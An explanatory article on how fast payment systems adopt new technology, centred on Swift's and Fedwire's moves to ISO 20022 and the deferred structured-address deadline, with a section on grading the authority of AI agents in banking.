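# How fast payment and banking systems adopt new technology, and what that implies for AI agents

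## How payment systems change, and how to time it

A payment system is the set of arrangements that lets a customer of one bank pay a customer of another. It runs on payment infrastructure, the shared systems banks use to send each other payment instructions and settle what they owe. CHAPS, the British system for high-value payments, carries about 0.5% of the country's payments by number but 92% by value, and in 2024 it settled an average of more than £344 billion each working day, according to the Bank of England's *A brief introduction to the Real-Time Gross Settlement system and CHAPS*.

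Trouble in a large payment system could spread to the rest of the economy, so governments regulate these systems closely and their operators make changes publicly. The operators publish plans and deadlines, postpone some of the deadlines, and count the banks that have switched. This has left an unusually good record of how long banks take to adopt a new technology.

AI agents are AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps, whereas chatbots only answer questions. Agents have begun to work inside banks and to pay for things on customers' behalf, and past changes in payments and banking are the obvious comparison. The comparison is easy to get wrong because the same change can appear to take three times as long depending on the date from which it is measured.

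### The path of one payment

The regional Federal Reserve Banks run the Fedwire Funds Service for large and urgent payments. Its median payment in 2024 was roughly $18,000, an amount a building firm in Ohio might owe a supplier in Texas. The average was $5.4 million (Federal Reserve, 2025), because most of the value comes from banks paying one another.

The firm first instructs its bank to pay the supplier. The bank checks that the instruction is genuine and that the firm has enough money, then deducts $18,000 from the firm's balance in the bank's core banking system, the software that holds accounts and balances and posts transactions to them. The supplier has not been paid at this point, because the firm's bank still has to deal with the supplier's bank. As the Bank of England explains, the payer's bank must both tell the payee's bank about the payment and pay that bank.

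On Fedwire, one message both orders a payment and settles it. The payer's bank sends a payment order to its Reserve Bank, usually by computer. A bank that makes very few transfers can telephone instead, and in 2014 it paid a $45 surcharge because Reserve Bank staff had to type the order in. According to the Federal Reserve's *Fedwire Funds Transfer System* (2014), Fedwire's software then checks the order's syntax and security controls, and may reject the order if the sending bank can't cover it from its balance or overdraft capacity. It then debits the sending bank's account at its Reserve Bank and credits the receiving bank's account. The payment becomes final when that credit happens or when the order goes out to the receiving bank, whichever comes first. The Federal Reserve calls such transfers "immediate, final, and irrevocable". In some insolvency cases a court can still make a supplier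 give money back, but this doesn't reverse the transfer.

Finally, the supplier's bank adds $18,000 to the supplier's balance. The New York State Senate's *Funds Transfer-Definitions*, part of the commercial code that also governs Fedwire payments, defines the transfer as legally complete once that bank accepts the payment order for the supplier.

Different authorities supervise each stage. If the firm uses a national bank, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises that bank, according to the OCC's *How do I determine which agency regulates my bank?* If the supplier uses a state-chartered bank that has not joined the Federal Reserve System, the OCC lists the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the state's regulator.

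| Stage | Who operates it | Who supervises it |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's account | The payer's bank (here a national bank) | OCC |
| Transfer between the two banks | The Reserve Banks, through Fedwire | The Federal Reserve's Board of Governors |
| The supplier's account | The payee's bank (here a state-chartered non-member) | FDIC and the state regulator |
| Message between banks, if the payment crosses a border | Swift | The G10 central banks, led by the National Bank of Belgium |

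The middle row is a little odd because the Federal Reserve both runs and oversees the system. According to the Federal Reserve's *Reserve Bank Systems*, the Board holds Fedwire to standards at least as strict as those for comparable private systems. It examines the service regularly and reviews prices and proposed material changes, so even the operator cannot alter Fedwire on its own.

A payment from Ohio to Osaka would have to go through intermediaries, because the two banks do not both hold accounts at the same central bank. The banks would send the instructions over Swift, a cooperative that connects more than 11,500 institutions, according to Swift's *Global financial community completes switch to ISO 20022* (2025). Swift carries messages and holds no customer money. Nikolaï Boeckx, who heads Swift oversight at the National Bank of Belgium, explains in Financial Forum's *Swift cooperative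 oversight group operational risks high-level expectations (HLE)* that Swift is neither a bank nor a financial market infrastructure in the regulatory sense. Central banks have therefore overseen it through memoranda of understanding, and they now want a Belgian law as a backstop.

Most everyday payments settle in batches. The operator of a retail payment system adds up what each bank owes the others over a cycle, often a day, and the banks settle only the difference. If one bank owes another £100 and is due £90 back, it pays only £10.

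### Changes a bank can make alone, and changes it cannot

Both banks in the Ohio example have to read the same message. A message standard is an agreed format for the data in a payment instruction, and ISO 20022 is the standard that has been replacing older formats around the world. Its founding document, ISO's *Financial services — UNIversal Financial Industry message scheme* (2004), separates what a message means from how a computer writes it down. A shared dictionary defines each item, and design rules turn the definitions into XML, a text format in which every item carries a label. An older message might hold the supplier's name and address as a few lines of loose text. Labelled fields keep the town and country separate, so software can check them without a person reading the message.

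The payer's bank gets little out of this if the payee's bank cannot read the labels, because somebody has to translate the message back and the extra data may be lost. A new message standard is therefore a network-level change, which works only when many institutions make it together. The law is not an obstacle, because under Regulation J, the Federal Reserve's rules for Fedwire in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), a standard such as ISO 20022 confers no legal status or responsibilities. The parties owe each other the same duties whatever the format, but they have to agree on software and a date.

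A firm-level change is one that an institution can make and benefit from alone. A bank that installs a better fraud detection model, for example, catches more fraud immediately, even if no other bank adopts one. Such a change can still be slow and expensive to make, and supervisors may want to inspect it, but the bank doesn't have to wait for other banks.

### Why each bank may wait for the others

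Economists say a product has a network effect when it is worth more to each user as more people use compatible products. Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, showed how this can hold back a better technology. If many users already have the old technology and the move has to be gradual, the first to switch bear most of the burden of being incompatible with everyone else. Farrell and Saloner called the resulting reluctance to switch "excess inertia".

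A small invented example shows how strong the pull can be. Ten banks exchange payments with one another in an old format. A bank that moves to the new format gains 1 a year for every other bank already using it, and loses 1 a year for every bank still on the old one, because it has to translate for them. A bank that stays put neither gains nor loses. Now let one bank move at the start of each year. In year *t* there are *t* − 1 others on the new format and 10 − *t* on the old, so each bank that has moved earns (*t* − 1) − (10 − *t*), or 2*t* − 11. That is a loss of 9 in the first year, 7 in the second and 5 in the third, with no profit until the sixth. Over ten years the totals come out like this:

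| Place in the queue | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th | 8th | 9th | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year total | 0 | 9 | 16 | 21 | 24 | 25 | 24 | 21 | 16 | 9 |

The first bank to move does all that work and only breaks even. If it also has to pay for software up front, it loses money. Each bank wants to wait until five others have moved, and if all ten wait, none of them moves. The banks may therefore never adopt the new format, even though it is plainly better and each would earn 9 a year, or 90 over the decade, if all ten moved on the first day.

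This is the case for a single-day switch, in which every user moves to the new system on the same date. It is also why translation matters so much during coexistence, when the old and new formats are both accepted. How much the early movers suffer depends on who pays for the translation.

Farrell and Saloner also described the opposite danger, "excess momentum". The example assumes that a bank loses nothing by staying on the old format, but once the other nine banks stop translating, the last one cannot pay anyone. Fear of being stranded this way can push banks to change faster than is good for them as a group.

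*Technology Adoption and Network Externalities in Financial Systems* (Kikuchi, 2026) examines when 17 of the world's largest banks adopted Swift gpi, a service for faster and trackable cross-border payments. Banks at the centre of the payment network adopted earlier, with a correlation of −0.69 between a bank's centrality and its adoption date. That fits the theory, since a well-connected bank has more to gain and its adoption matters more to other banks. But the sample is small and includes only very large banks, so it is weak evidence about small institutions such as credit unions. The paper also cites work by Crouzet and colleagues on India, where a temporary shortage of cash produced a lasting rise in the use of digital wallets. Crouzet and colleagues attribute 45% of the response to users gaining from each other's adoption. If that is right, a short push can produce lasting adoption,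 provided it gets a network past the point where joining is worthwhile.

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis complained that people treat each new technology as unlike anything before it, and they doubted that markets handle goods with network effects so much worse than ordinary ones. They may be right about consumer products. Payment systems are unusual, though, because an operator or regulator can often set a date for everyone to switch. This can quickly stop banks from waiting for one another, but it can also lead them to wait for the date.

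In May 2024 the Federal Reserve Board proposed opening Fedwire on weekends and holidays, and received 145 comment letters. Large banks mostly approved, but small and midsize banks mostly did not, citing staff costs and competition from larger rivals. Several groups, including large banks, said the benefits would depend on whether other banks chose to take part. In November 2025 the Board settled on six days a week instead of seven, starting in 2028 or 2029.

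### Five dates and a measure of delay

Any of these changes has several dates that somebody could call the beginning or the end. Five of them are worth keeping apart:

- Standard published: the first edition of the standard comes out. Where a change has no formal standard, the nearest match is the date when a usable version of the technology first existed.
- Decision taken: a body with the power to make the change happen commits to it. For a network-level change this is usually an operator or a regulator, and for a firm-level change it is the bank.
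- First live use: the first real transactions go through, as opposed to tests.
- Near-complete use: at least 90% of the relevant traffic uses the new technology.
- Old system switched off: nobody can use the old technology any more.

ISO published ISO 20022 in 2004, the financial industry chose it for cross-border payments in 2018, and Swift required it from November 2025. The change took about 21 years from publication, or about seven from the industry's decision.

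Both figures are valid. Starting at publication measures how long a usable idea took to reach everyone, though nobody may have been trying to adopt it for much of that time. An international standard needs the approval of 75% of the national bodies that vote on it, but that approval doesn't oblige any bank to use it. Starting at the decision is fairer to the engineers, but it leaves out the years when each bank was waiting for the others, which is the delay that excess inertia causes. Starting at first live use makes banks look quicker still, because most of the building work is over by then.

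Slippage is the time between the first announced date of a change and the date it happened, and it indicates how well the planners understood the job. A project that postpones its deadline three times and then meets the last one has still slipped by the full time since the original date. Fedwire's longer hours will have slipped only if they haven't started by the end of 2029. A change can also be slow without slipping, if its planners allowed ten years and it took ten years.

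### What an AI agent is allowed to do

AI agents need one more scale, because "banks use agents" could describe agents with very different powers. An agent's authority level is what it may do, and there are five levels: read data, propose an action, act after approval, act within set limits, and act without limits. For the Ohio firm, an agent with the lowest authority could look at invoices and balances. An agent that may propose could also draft the $18,000 payment but couldn't send it. An agent that acts after approval could send the payment once an employee agrees. One that acts within set limits might pay known suppliers up to $20,000 without asking, and one without limits could pay anyone any amount. Moving from proposing to acting is a big step because a Fedwire transfer is irrevocable.

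Grading machines this way is an old idea. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) relates its levels to Sheridan and Verplank's scale of automation, and a standard set of levels for self-driving cars has shaped regulation in that industry. The most similar scale for AI agents is in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), by Feng and colleagues, which grades an agent by the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts this scale and calls for stricter controls at each higher level.

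The two scales can rank the same agent differently. An agent that reads bank statements without human involvement ranks highest on Feng and colleagues' scale but has the lowest authority level, because it cannot move money. A bank's supervisor is likely to care more about its authority level. Feng and colleagues also note that people asked for approval stop paying attention and approve whatever appears, which is a problem for any scale that includes approval. An agent that formally needs approval may then be acting without limits.

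By late 2026 the strongest agents, working alone or in large teams, often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) points out that most agents are still not fully autonomous, and people still help direct or check their work. The review distinguishes how well an agent performs on tests (its capability) from how far it acts without its user (its autonomy). Capability can jump with a new model release, but a bank still has to grant the agent authority to act.

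The five dates need to be set separately for each level of authority given to agents, because near-complete use of agents that read documents could come many years before near-complete use of agents that send money. An agent that sorts documents inside one bank looks like a firm-level change, while an agent that pays a shop for a customer looks more like a new message standard, because the shop and the customer's bank must both accept it. It is unclear which of these timelines, if any, applies to agents.

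## Swift's move to a new message standard, 2018 to 2026

Swift's change of message standard required thousands of institutions in more than 200 countries and territories to switch together. Swift published the dates for the change and the share of payments that had switched.

For decades banks wrote their cross-border instructions in Swift's MT format, whose loose lines of text ISO 20022 replaced with labelled fields. Isabel, a Belgian company that makes payment software for businesses, illustrates the two ways of writing an address with one in Antwerp, which looks roughly like this:

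| Free text | Labelled fields |
|---|---|
| Hoogstraat 156 | Street: Hoogstraat |
| 2000 Antwerp | Building number: 156 |
| | Postcode: 2000 |
| | Town: Antwerp |
| | Country: BE |

People can read either version, but software has to guess which part of the free text is the town. Banks also check payments against sanctions lists, and their software could, for example, stop a payment to a shop on Cuba Street in Wellington because the address appears to mention Cuba. *Cross-Border Payments Face Key SWIFT Deadline* (Ritchie, 2026) cites industry estimates that 5% to 10% of payments set off a sanctions alert that somebody has to review by hand.

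### The start slipped and the end did not

The financial industry chose ISO 20022 for cross-border payments in 2018 and planned to start using it in November 2021. Swift then postponed the start by a year. According to the Australian trade publication FST, Swift said this would let banks adopt the standard "at their own pace" and save them from investing in a stopgap they would soon replace.

Swift's new system was running by August 2022, and banks that wanted to could already exchange the new messages. On 20 October, only weeks before the general start, the European Central Bank postponed the euro area's own move to ISO 20022 by four months. A week later Swift moved its start to 20 March 2023, reporting that an "overwhelming majority" of its users wanted the two changes aligned (Swift, 2022). This time the delay came from another network. Swift called the new date "definitive" and kept to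 it.

Coexistence ended on 22 November 2025, as planned. Because it had started 16 months late, it lasted 32 months instead of four years.

Swift met the final date partly by reducing the work due by then. In 2024, at its users' request, it gave priority to payment instructions and left other kinds of message for later, according to Swift's *ISO 20022 in bytes for payments* (2025). Banks may use old-format messages to cancel a payment until November 2027. Companies can still send payment requests to their banks in an MT format, and Swift's *ISO 20022 in bytes for payments* (2026) gives no date by which they must stop. The switch-off therefore covers only payment instructions between banks, and means only that Swift no longer delivers them in the old format.

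### How translation let banks wait

During the coexistence period, Swift converted messages between the two formats, according to *Swift*, an article on the payments news site PYMNTS. A bank that had moved to ISO 20022 could therefore send a message in that format without checking whether the receiving bank could read it.

Swift's method for receivers, "in-flow translation", delivers the new message with an old-format copy embedded in it. A bank whose software reads only MT can process the payment using the copy. The copy may not have room for all the extra data, so a bank that relies on it benefits less from the change.

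This removed the main penalty for moving early. In the invented example of ten banks, a bank that had moved lost 1 a year for every bank still on the old format, because it had to translate for them. If the network translates free of charge, that loss disappears, and the first bank to move earns 45 over ten years instead of 0. But the fifth bank to move earns 39, so a bank gives up only 6 by waiting four years. It gives up nothing in the first year, when no other bank could exchange the new messages with it, and only 1 in the second. A bank facing a large software bill could reasonably decide to pay it later.

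Because translation kept every bank connected, banks felt little pressure from one another to move, and it had to come from Swift's deadline instead.

Swift kept translating messages after the deadline. FXC Intelligence's *Is the industry ready for the ISO 20022 switch?* (2025) describes what Swift called a "last-resort contingency plan". Swift would convert certain MT instructions from senders that weren't ready, and would keep supplying an embedded copy to receivers that weren't ready. It began charging for both services. An instruction outside the plan would fail, and the sender would have to repair and resend it.

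### Would banks have got there without a deadline?

Banks sent about 26% of cross-border payment instructions in the new format in August 2024 and 35% in February 2025, according to FXC Intelligence.

New technologies often spread along an S-shaped logistic curve. Use grows slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as fewer people are left to convert. On such a curve, the odds (the share that has moved divided by the share that hasn't) grow by the same factor in each equal period. In the six months from August 2024, the odds grew by a factor of 1.53, from 26/74 (0.351) to 35/65 (0.538).

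The deadline was nine months after February, which is one and a half of these periods. The odds should then have been 0.538 × 1.53^1.5, or about 1.02, which corresponds to a share of roughly 50%. The actual figure was 97%:

| Date | Share in the new format | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 26% | 26% (fitted) |
| February 2025 | 35% | 35% (fitted) |
| August 2025 | More than 50% | 45% |
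| 24 November 2025 | 97% | 50% |
| August 2026 | More than 98% | 66% |

If banks had followed the curve, they would have reached 90% in mid-2028 and 97% in late 2029. They were ahead of it by August 2025, presumably because many had timed their projects to finish shortly before the deadline.

Two points can't show that adoption follows a logistic curve, since a logistic curve can pass through any two. The choice of curve matters little here, though, because a straight line through the same points gives 48.5% at the deadline. A bigger problem is that any smooth curve is a poor model of this network. According to FXC Intelligence, Swift's 175 largest senders account for 86% of payment instructions, so an average bank in that group adds about half a percentage point to the total when it switches completely. Several of them switching in the same month would produce a jump.

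But the 175 big banks cannot explain the whole rise. If all of them had moved and nobody else had, the share would have been 86%. It reached 97%, so other institutions must have moved at least 11 of the remaining 14 percentage points. Swift had published no forecast for these smaller senders. So many of them seem unlikely to have switched by the same weekend without a deadline.

The 97% counts instructions that banks sent in the new format, and automatic conversion handled the other 3%. Conversion helped more by letting Swift keep the deadline without blocking large numbers of payments. If a bank missed the date, Swift could often convert the bank's instructions for a fee, and its customers' payments would still arrive.

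The 97% share of messages in the new format is a good measure of the network's progress but a poor measure of how far each bank has rebuilt its internal systems. A bank can keep its old software and convert each message just before sending it. In August 2025 Swift told institutions that had not yet started that they were unlikely to be "fully ISO native" in time, and pointed them to the contingency measures.

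### The same address in a new format

The format change did not require banks to use the new fields. An ISO 20022 message can also hold free-text address lines, so a bank could meet the November 2025 deadline by copying "Hoogstraat 156" and "2000 Antwerp" into two of them. Software that read the message would still have to infer which part was the town.

In 2023 Swift's users decided to stop allowing addresses written entirely in free text from November 2026. From 14 November, nearly all cross-border payment messages would have to give at least each party's town and country in separate fields, according to Swift's *ISO 20022* guidance. A bank could still identify itself by its standard code alone. For everyone else, the street could stay in free text, a format called a hybrid address, which Swift had accepted since November 2025 to give banks a year to adjust. After the deadline the network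 would reject messages that broke the rule.

Swift told banks in March 2026 that about 65% of payment messages still contained unstructured addresses. It then published separate figures for payers and payees, and those fell by about one percentage point a month:

| Month in 2026 | Payers' addresses still unstructured | Payees' addresses still unstructured |
|---|---|---|
| April | 61.2% | 62.9% |
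| June | 60.1% | 61.4% |
| July | 58.3% | 59.3% |

The June figures come from IntellectEU (2026), a software vendor that quotes Swift's data. The July figures come from PYMNTS's *ISO 20022’s Next Phase Stalled by Corporate Data Gaps* (2026). At that rate, about 54% of the addresses would still have broken the rule in November.

A late surge was possible, because the earlier format change had reached only a little over half of instructions three months before its own deadline. But this time Swift could not offer a fallback for payments that failed. Swift's *ISO 20022 milestone for November 2026* (2026) explained that address information has to come from whoever starts the payment, and concluded that "the November deadline must be adhered to". The lack of a fallback gave banks a reason to hurry, but it also made the deadline much riskier to enforce.

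### Why the data was harder than the format

Swift could convert an old message without consulting the customer because the message already contained what the payment needed, but it cannot supply a town that is missing from an address.

Suppose the building firm in Ohio pays a supplier in Osaka. The bank knows the firm's address because the firm is its customer, but the supplier's address is probably in the firm's accounting software, where somebody may have typed it into a single box years ago. The bank can redesign its payment form to ask for the town and country, but the firm has to find them for every foreign supplier. If the firm uploads its payments as a file, it may also have to wait for its software vendor to change the file format.

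Swift's figures fit this account, as banks had made more progress with their own customers' addresses than with those their customers had to supply. PYMNTS reported that in July 2026, 36.9% of payers' addresses were structured or hybrid, compared with 27% of payees' addresses. (These shares and the ones in the table do not add up to 100%, probably because some messages had no postal address.)

Banks and companies could also be waiting for each other. Marianna Polykrati, the treasurer of the fish-farming company Avramar, told Ritchie that many companies were still waiting for detailed specifications from their banks. Surath Sengupta of Lloyds, a British bank, said in the same article that companies often have most of the information already but store it inconsistently across their accounting and treasury systems.

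Not all addresses fit neatly into labelled fields. Pratiksha Pathak, head of payments at the consultancy RedCompass Labs, notes in *The hidden cost of ISO 20022 messages* that Indian addresses often include landmarks, such as "near City Mall, opposite the bus stop". A bank may struggle to put these into separate fields. Pathak adds that cleaning up addresses affects a bank's core banking system, customer files, sanctions checks and procedures for new customers.

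A deadline can also produce messages that pass the check but lack the required information. The Payments Market Practice Group, an industry body, warned in its July newsletter (PMPG, 2026) that some senders were already writing "NOTPROVIDED" in the town field. The network would accept these messages because the field was not empty, but a bank later in the payment chain might delay the payment, ask for the missing information or send the money back. If every sender had done this, Swift could have reported full adoption with little improvement in the data.

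Swift offers banks a free, open-source AI model that turns free-text addresses into labelled fields. This should help with the many addresses where the town is present but in the wrong place. The model can find Antwerp in "2000 Antwerp", but it cannot reliably supply a town that nobody recorded, so somebody still has to ask customers for missing information. IntellectEU, which sells a similar tool, advises banks to test on their own records and identify the ones that need further checks.

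The domestic payment systems that pass payments to and from Swift were another obstacle. Operators for the largest currencies had planned to make the change on the same date, but according to Swift's guidance, about 65 other systems had no plans to do so. A payment that started in one of those systems with a free-text address would fail when it reached Swift's network, even if every bank involved was ready. Swift expected this to hurt smaller banks and emerging markets most.

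### What banks said about their readiness

The most detailed survey of banks' readiness comes from RedCompass Labs, which sells migration services to banks. It questioned 308 senior payments professionals in Europe and North America and published the results in March 2026. Payment Expert's *Banks warned not to slow ISO 20022 preparations following delay* (2026) gives the main findings:

- 44% of banks were not on track to meet the address deadline.
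- On average, 32% of customer address records were unstructured.
- 60% of institutions had gaps in the core banking systems that they needed to support the new fields.
- Banks had spent about $20 million each on average, and larger institutions more than $30 million.

The survey's exact percentages call for caution because RedCompass Labs gains when banks worry about being late, the respondents were judging their own progress, and the survey left out Asia, Africa and Latin America. Still, the respondents don't seem to have been too pessimistic. They put the unstructured share of their customer records at about a third, when Swift was finding unstructured addresses in about 65% of messages. The two figures measure different things, since a bank's customer records leave out most of the foreign suppliers its customers pay. A bank that looked only at its own records could therefore easily have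 thought it was closer to ready than it was.

Large banks seem to have found the move harder. One in five banks with more than $250 billion in assets called the deadline unrealistic, compared with one in 20 smaller banks. By contrast, Kikuchi found that the best-connected of the world's largest banks were the first to adopt Swift gpi, a faster payment service. Both findings could hold if large banks gain more from new payment services but also have more old systems and more customer records to repair. An average of $20 million per bank is also a lot to spend when many banks still expected to be late.

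### The deferral

On 27 August 2026, eleven weeks before the deadline, Swift deferred every payment change in that year's release. Swift (2026) explained that large parts of the industry in every region could not meet the requirement, and that several national communities had formally asked for more time. It said it would separately phase in the changes unrelated to addresses.

Operators of other systems then had to decide whether to follow. The Bank of England deferred its whole November release for CHAPS and its settlement system because it judged that separating the changes so late would be risky. The Federal Reserve moved its planned Fedwire release to November 2027, PYMNTS reported. The euro area's central banks kept their November releases but moved them from 14 to 28 November, according to the securities settlement firm Clearstream (2026).

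The deferral caused problems for some banks that had prepared on time. They had already set their systems to reject free-text addresses, and would now block legitimate payments from banks still using them. RedCompass Labs' *Swift delays ISO 20022 structured address deadline* (2026) advised them to loosen those checks but keep the rules for later. The early banks' preparation still had some value, since Swift already accepts structured addresses. But the banks that had prepared least gained the most from the delay, and they may take the next deadline less seriously.

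Few people in the industry could have been sure whether Swift would postpone the deadline. Pathak told Ritchie that some banks were still hoping for a delay, and added, "They're not moving the deadline." Swift had moved it three weeks before Global Finance magazine published the interview online on 17 September.

Swift promised an update on the new timetable by December 2026, but it does not appear to have announced a new date by 5 December. The Bank of England's *ISO 20022* guidance gives November 2027 as the current expected date for CHAPS, subject to confirmation by the Bank, Swift and others. If Swift chooses the same month, the address change will take effect a year late and four years after the industry agreed to it.

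## Fedwire's single-day switch, 2017 to 2025

Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large and urgent payments, switched to the ISO 20022 message format without ever accepting both formats at once. Banks sent payment orders in Fedwire's own older format through Friday 11 July 2025, and from Monday 14 July Fedwire accepted only the new one. The Reserve Banks had announced their first timetable almost eight years earlier and later changed both the method and the date.

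Fedwire was settling more than $4.7 trillion a day on average at the time of the switch, according to Federal Reserve Financial Services, the Reserve Banks' payments business. It is open 22 hours a day, so about $214 billion moves in an average hour. PYMNTS's *Banks Turn $5.3 Million Wires Into Strategic Assets* (2026) puts the average payment in 2025 at $5.3 million, which implies nearly 900,000 payments a day. The main alternative is The Clearing House's private system, CHIPS, which averaged $2.014 trillion a day in 2025, according to the company's *CHIPS® Delivers Record Value and Resilience for Participants in 2025* (2026).

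A Fedwire outage would delay large financial market transactions and the dollar side of many cross-border payments, as well as ordinary business bills. A fault that garbled messages would be harder to repair, because transfers are irrevocable and a bank that has paid the wrong party can only ask the receiving bank to return the money. A single transfer can be worth up to a cent less than $10 billion, according to the Federal Reserve.

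### Four timetables in eight years

In late 2012 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and other payment organisations formed a group to study whether the United States should adopt ISO 20022, according to the Federal Reserve Board's *New Message Format for the Fedwire® Funds Service* (2018). In 2015 the Federal Reserve recommended that the industry plan for it. The Reserve Banks and The Clearing House then surveyed more than 2,300 Fedwire customers, software vendors and others about how and when to do it. The first timetable came two years later:

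| Announced | Timetable | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| October 2017 | Three phases, from 23 November 2020 to late 2023 | (first timetable) |
| September 2019 | Paused | An industry body asked for a single-day switch |
| October 2021 | One day, no earlier than November 2023 | Redesign after the pause |
| June 2022 | 10 March 2025 | Banks wanted more testing time and were also preparing for FedNow |
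| February 2025 | 14 July 2025 | Some customers and vendors were not ready |

A request from the Payments Market Practice Group prompted the pause. The group wanted the operators of large payment systems around the world to adopt the full new format in one step. It argued that banks would be ready because they were already investing to prepare for Swift's change and the euro area's, both then due in November 2021. Within about a year, both dates had slipped to November 2022.

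The Reserve Banks took two years to redesign the plan. In *New Message Format for the Fedwire Funds Service* (2021), the Federal Reserve Board formally adopted the standard and proposed a single-day switch no earlier than November 2023. The old plan would have ended in the same month, so the redesign had not yet delayed the planned finish, but it left banks only about two years to prepare for everything at once.

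Most commenters on the date asked for another 6 to 12 months. They wanted more time to test, and they were worried about FedNow, the Federal Reserve's new instant payment service, due in 2023. Small community banks relied on the same few technology staff and vendors for both projects, and some banks also had to make Swift's change.

The Board delayed the switch by 16 months, to 10 March 2025. It chose the new date in June 2022, according to Finextra's *How many times has the ISO 20022 deadline been changed or delayed?*, and published the details that October in the Federal Reserve Board's *New Message Format for the Fedwire Funds Service* (2022). The date avoided public holidays, month-ends and the winter weeks when many firms freeze their software. The Reserve Banks also put more staff and money into the format change. The Board had planned to consult on longer Fedwire hours in 2022, but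 did not do so until May 2024.

The last delay came weeks before the switch planned for 10 March. In *ISO® 20022 implementation rescheduled to July 14 for the Fedwire® Funds Service*, Federal Reserve Financial Services said it had considered industry requests and its own assessment of customers' readiness, and wanted to give more time to "customers and vendors who are not ready". Banks that were ready had to make sure their systems would still process the old format after 10 March.

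The switch finished about 20 months after the first planned date of November 2023. The June 2022 decision added 16 months and the last delay added four.

### Phases or a single day

The original plan would have moved banks to the new format gradually, in three phases. In the first, the Reserve Banks would have brought the old format closer to Swift's, for example by no longer allowing free-text entries for payers and payees. In the second, from March 2022 to August 2023, groups of banks would have moved in turn to a restricted version of ISO 20022, and Fedwire would have translated messages between banks using different formats. The third would have introduced full ISO 20022 messages, with all the extra data.

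This plan had safety advantages. The first group would have found faults while most of the money was still moving in the old format. The Reserve Banks would also have kept the old format for at least three months after the last group moved, in case a bank had to go back to it.

But under the phased plan, banks would have done a lot of work before getting anything new. In the second phase, addresses would still have been limited to three lines of 35 characters, and messages would have had room for only one intermediary bank, although the full standard allows three. Banks would also have had to prepare for three deadlines. A payment might have arrived through Swift with more data than the restricted messages could hold, and somebody would have had to remove some of it. The Payments Market Practice Group considered this an operational risk.

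A single-day switch needs only one round of software development and testing. Banks also have no reason to wait for one another, because they all switch at once.

In a single-day switch, a fault could affect every bank at once, and a bank that isn't ready can't join a later group. If enough banks or their vendors are late, the operator has to either cut them off or delay the switch for everyone. The Reserve Banks faced this choice in February 2025 and chose to delay.

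Small banks had expected some of this. The Federal Reserve Board received 60 letters about the single-day plan, and the vast majority of those that expressed a preference supported it. Three commenters, including a major trade association for community banks, objected that it would cost too much, strain testing capacity and make the change riskier. The association later told Reserve Bank staff that it could accept a single day if the date moved well past November 2023 and banks had a full year to test, and both conditions were met.

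Two commenters suggested that the Reserve Banks build a service to translate old messages for banks that missed the date. The Reserve Banks concluded that this would delay the project further, so Fedwire had no equivalent of the paid conversion that Swift offered to late banks. A bank whose own software failed could enter payments through the Reserve Banks' web application, which might work for a few dozen payments a day but probably not for several thousand.

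### Testing and the decision to go ahead

The Board set three stages of testing, each closer to real conditions than the last:

1. A bank submitted sample messages to an online tool, which checked that they had the required fields and that no entry was too long or used a forbidden character.
2. The bank then used a separate test version of Fedwire, where it could also exchange messages with other banks. The Board had proposed opening this 9 to 12 months before the switch, and after the comments it promised at least 12.
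3. On selected Saturdays, the bank tried its new messages on the system that handles real payments.

Institutions with their own direct computer connection to Fedwire had to confirm that they had completed every stage, as did banks that uploaded 100 or more payments a day from their own software. The Board had proposed a threshold of 20 a day in 2021, and raising it to 100 in the final rule excused many smaller users. This was a reasonable risk for banks that typed their payments into the web application, because the Reserve Banks would update the application themselves. It was less clearly safe for a bank that uploaded 90 payments a day and depended on a vendor's software.

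A public dashboard was to show how far each type of user had got, partly to give early warning of delays.

The Board also changed the rules for calling off the switch. It first proposed letting the Reserve Banks return to the old format if something went wrong on the Saturday before, which would have given banks two days' notice. One commenter replied that some banks need a week or more to approve a change to their systems. Another pointed out that a bank might already have prepared large numbers of payments in the new format and would have to convert them back.

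Under the final rule, the Reserve Banks had to announce a "go" or "no go" decision at least two weeks ahead. After a "go", they could not change the software again until they installed it on the Saturday before the switch. Once it was installed, they could not return to the old format, so they would have to write and test a correction for any fault while Fedwire stayed on the new one. This spared everyone the cost of keeping two formats running, but testing had to find any serious fault beforehand.

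The operator promised to decide by 27 June whether the July switch would go ahead. On 18 June, 26 days before the switch, it confirmed the date in Federal Reserve Financial Services' *Confirmed* (2025) and advised banks to keep testing until 11 July.

### How the switch went

The change took effect on 14 July as planned. Federal Reserve Financial Services (2025), which operates Fedwire, called it "a successful implementation" in a letter to customers later that year, though it was judging its own project.

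The Federal Reserve Board's *Federal Reserve Bank Services* (2025) reports that Fedwire's volume from January to August 2025 was 3.5% higher than in the same months of 2024, and that the Board expected it to stay near that level for the rest of the year. Payments evidently did not collapse, but only seven weeks of that period came after the switch, and the volume would still include payments that staff had to correct by hand.

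The Board also raised Fedwire's fees for 2026, mainly to cover the cost of the format change. The monthly charge for the busiest users, those with more than 90,000 messages a month, rose from $500 to $600, and the basic participation fee rose from $120 to $125. The Board estimated the average increase for Fedwire and a related settlement service at 2.8%, which is small for a project of this size. The increase covers only the Reserve Banks' costs, and each bank had to pay for its own software.

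On Fedwire, first live use, near-complete use and the end of the old system all fell on the same day. On Swift's network, first live use and the end of the old system were 32 months apart. Even so, the two networks finished within about four months of each other, and both took 21 years from the publication of the standard. Banks on Swift could delay while the old and new formats coexisted, whereas Fedwire's delay came before anyone had sent a real payment in the new format. Under Fedwire's original phased plan, the first group would have started in March 2022, more than three years before the actual switch.

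### How one operator's delay moved the others

Several other large-value systems were making the same change, and their dates moved too. The table gives the dates for the full new format, mostly from Finextra:

| System | Earlier dates | Rescheduled to | Reason for the last delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| T2 (euro area) | November 2021, then November 2022 | March 2023 | Some countries needed more time to test |
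| Lynx (Canada) | November 2022 | March 2023 | To stay in step with Swift and the euro area |
| CHAPS (United Kingdom) | February 2023, then April 2023 | June 2023 | Finextra gives none |
| CHIPS (United States) | November 2023 | April 2024 | Participants recommended it after other systems' delays |

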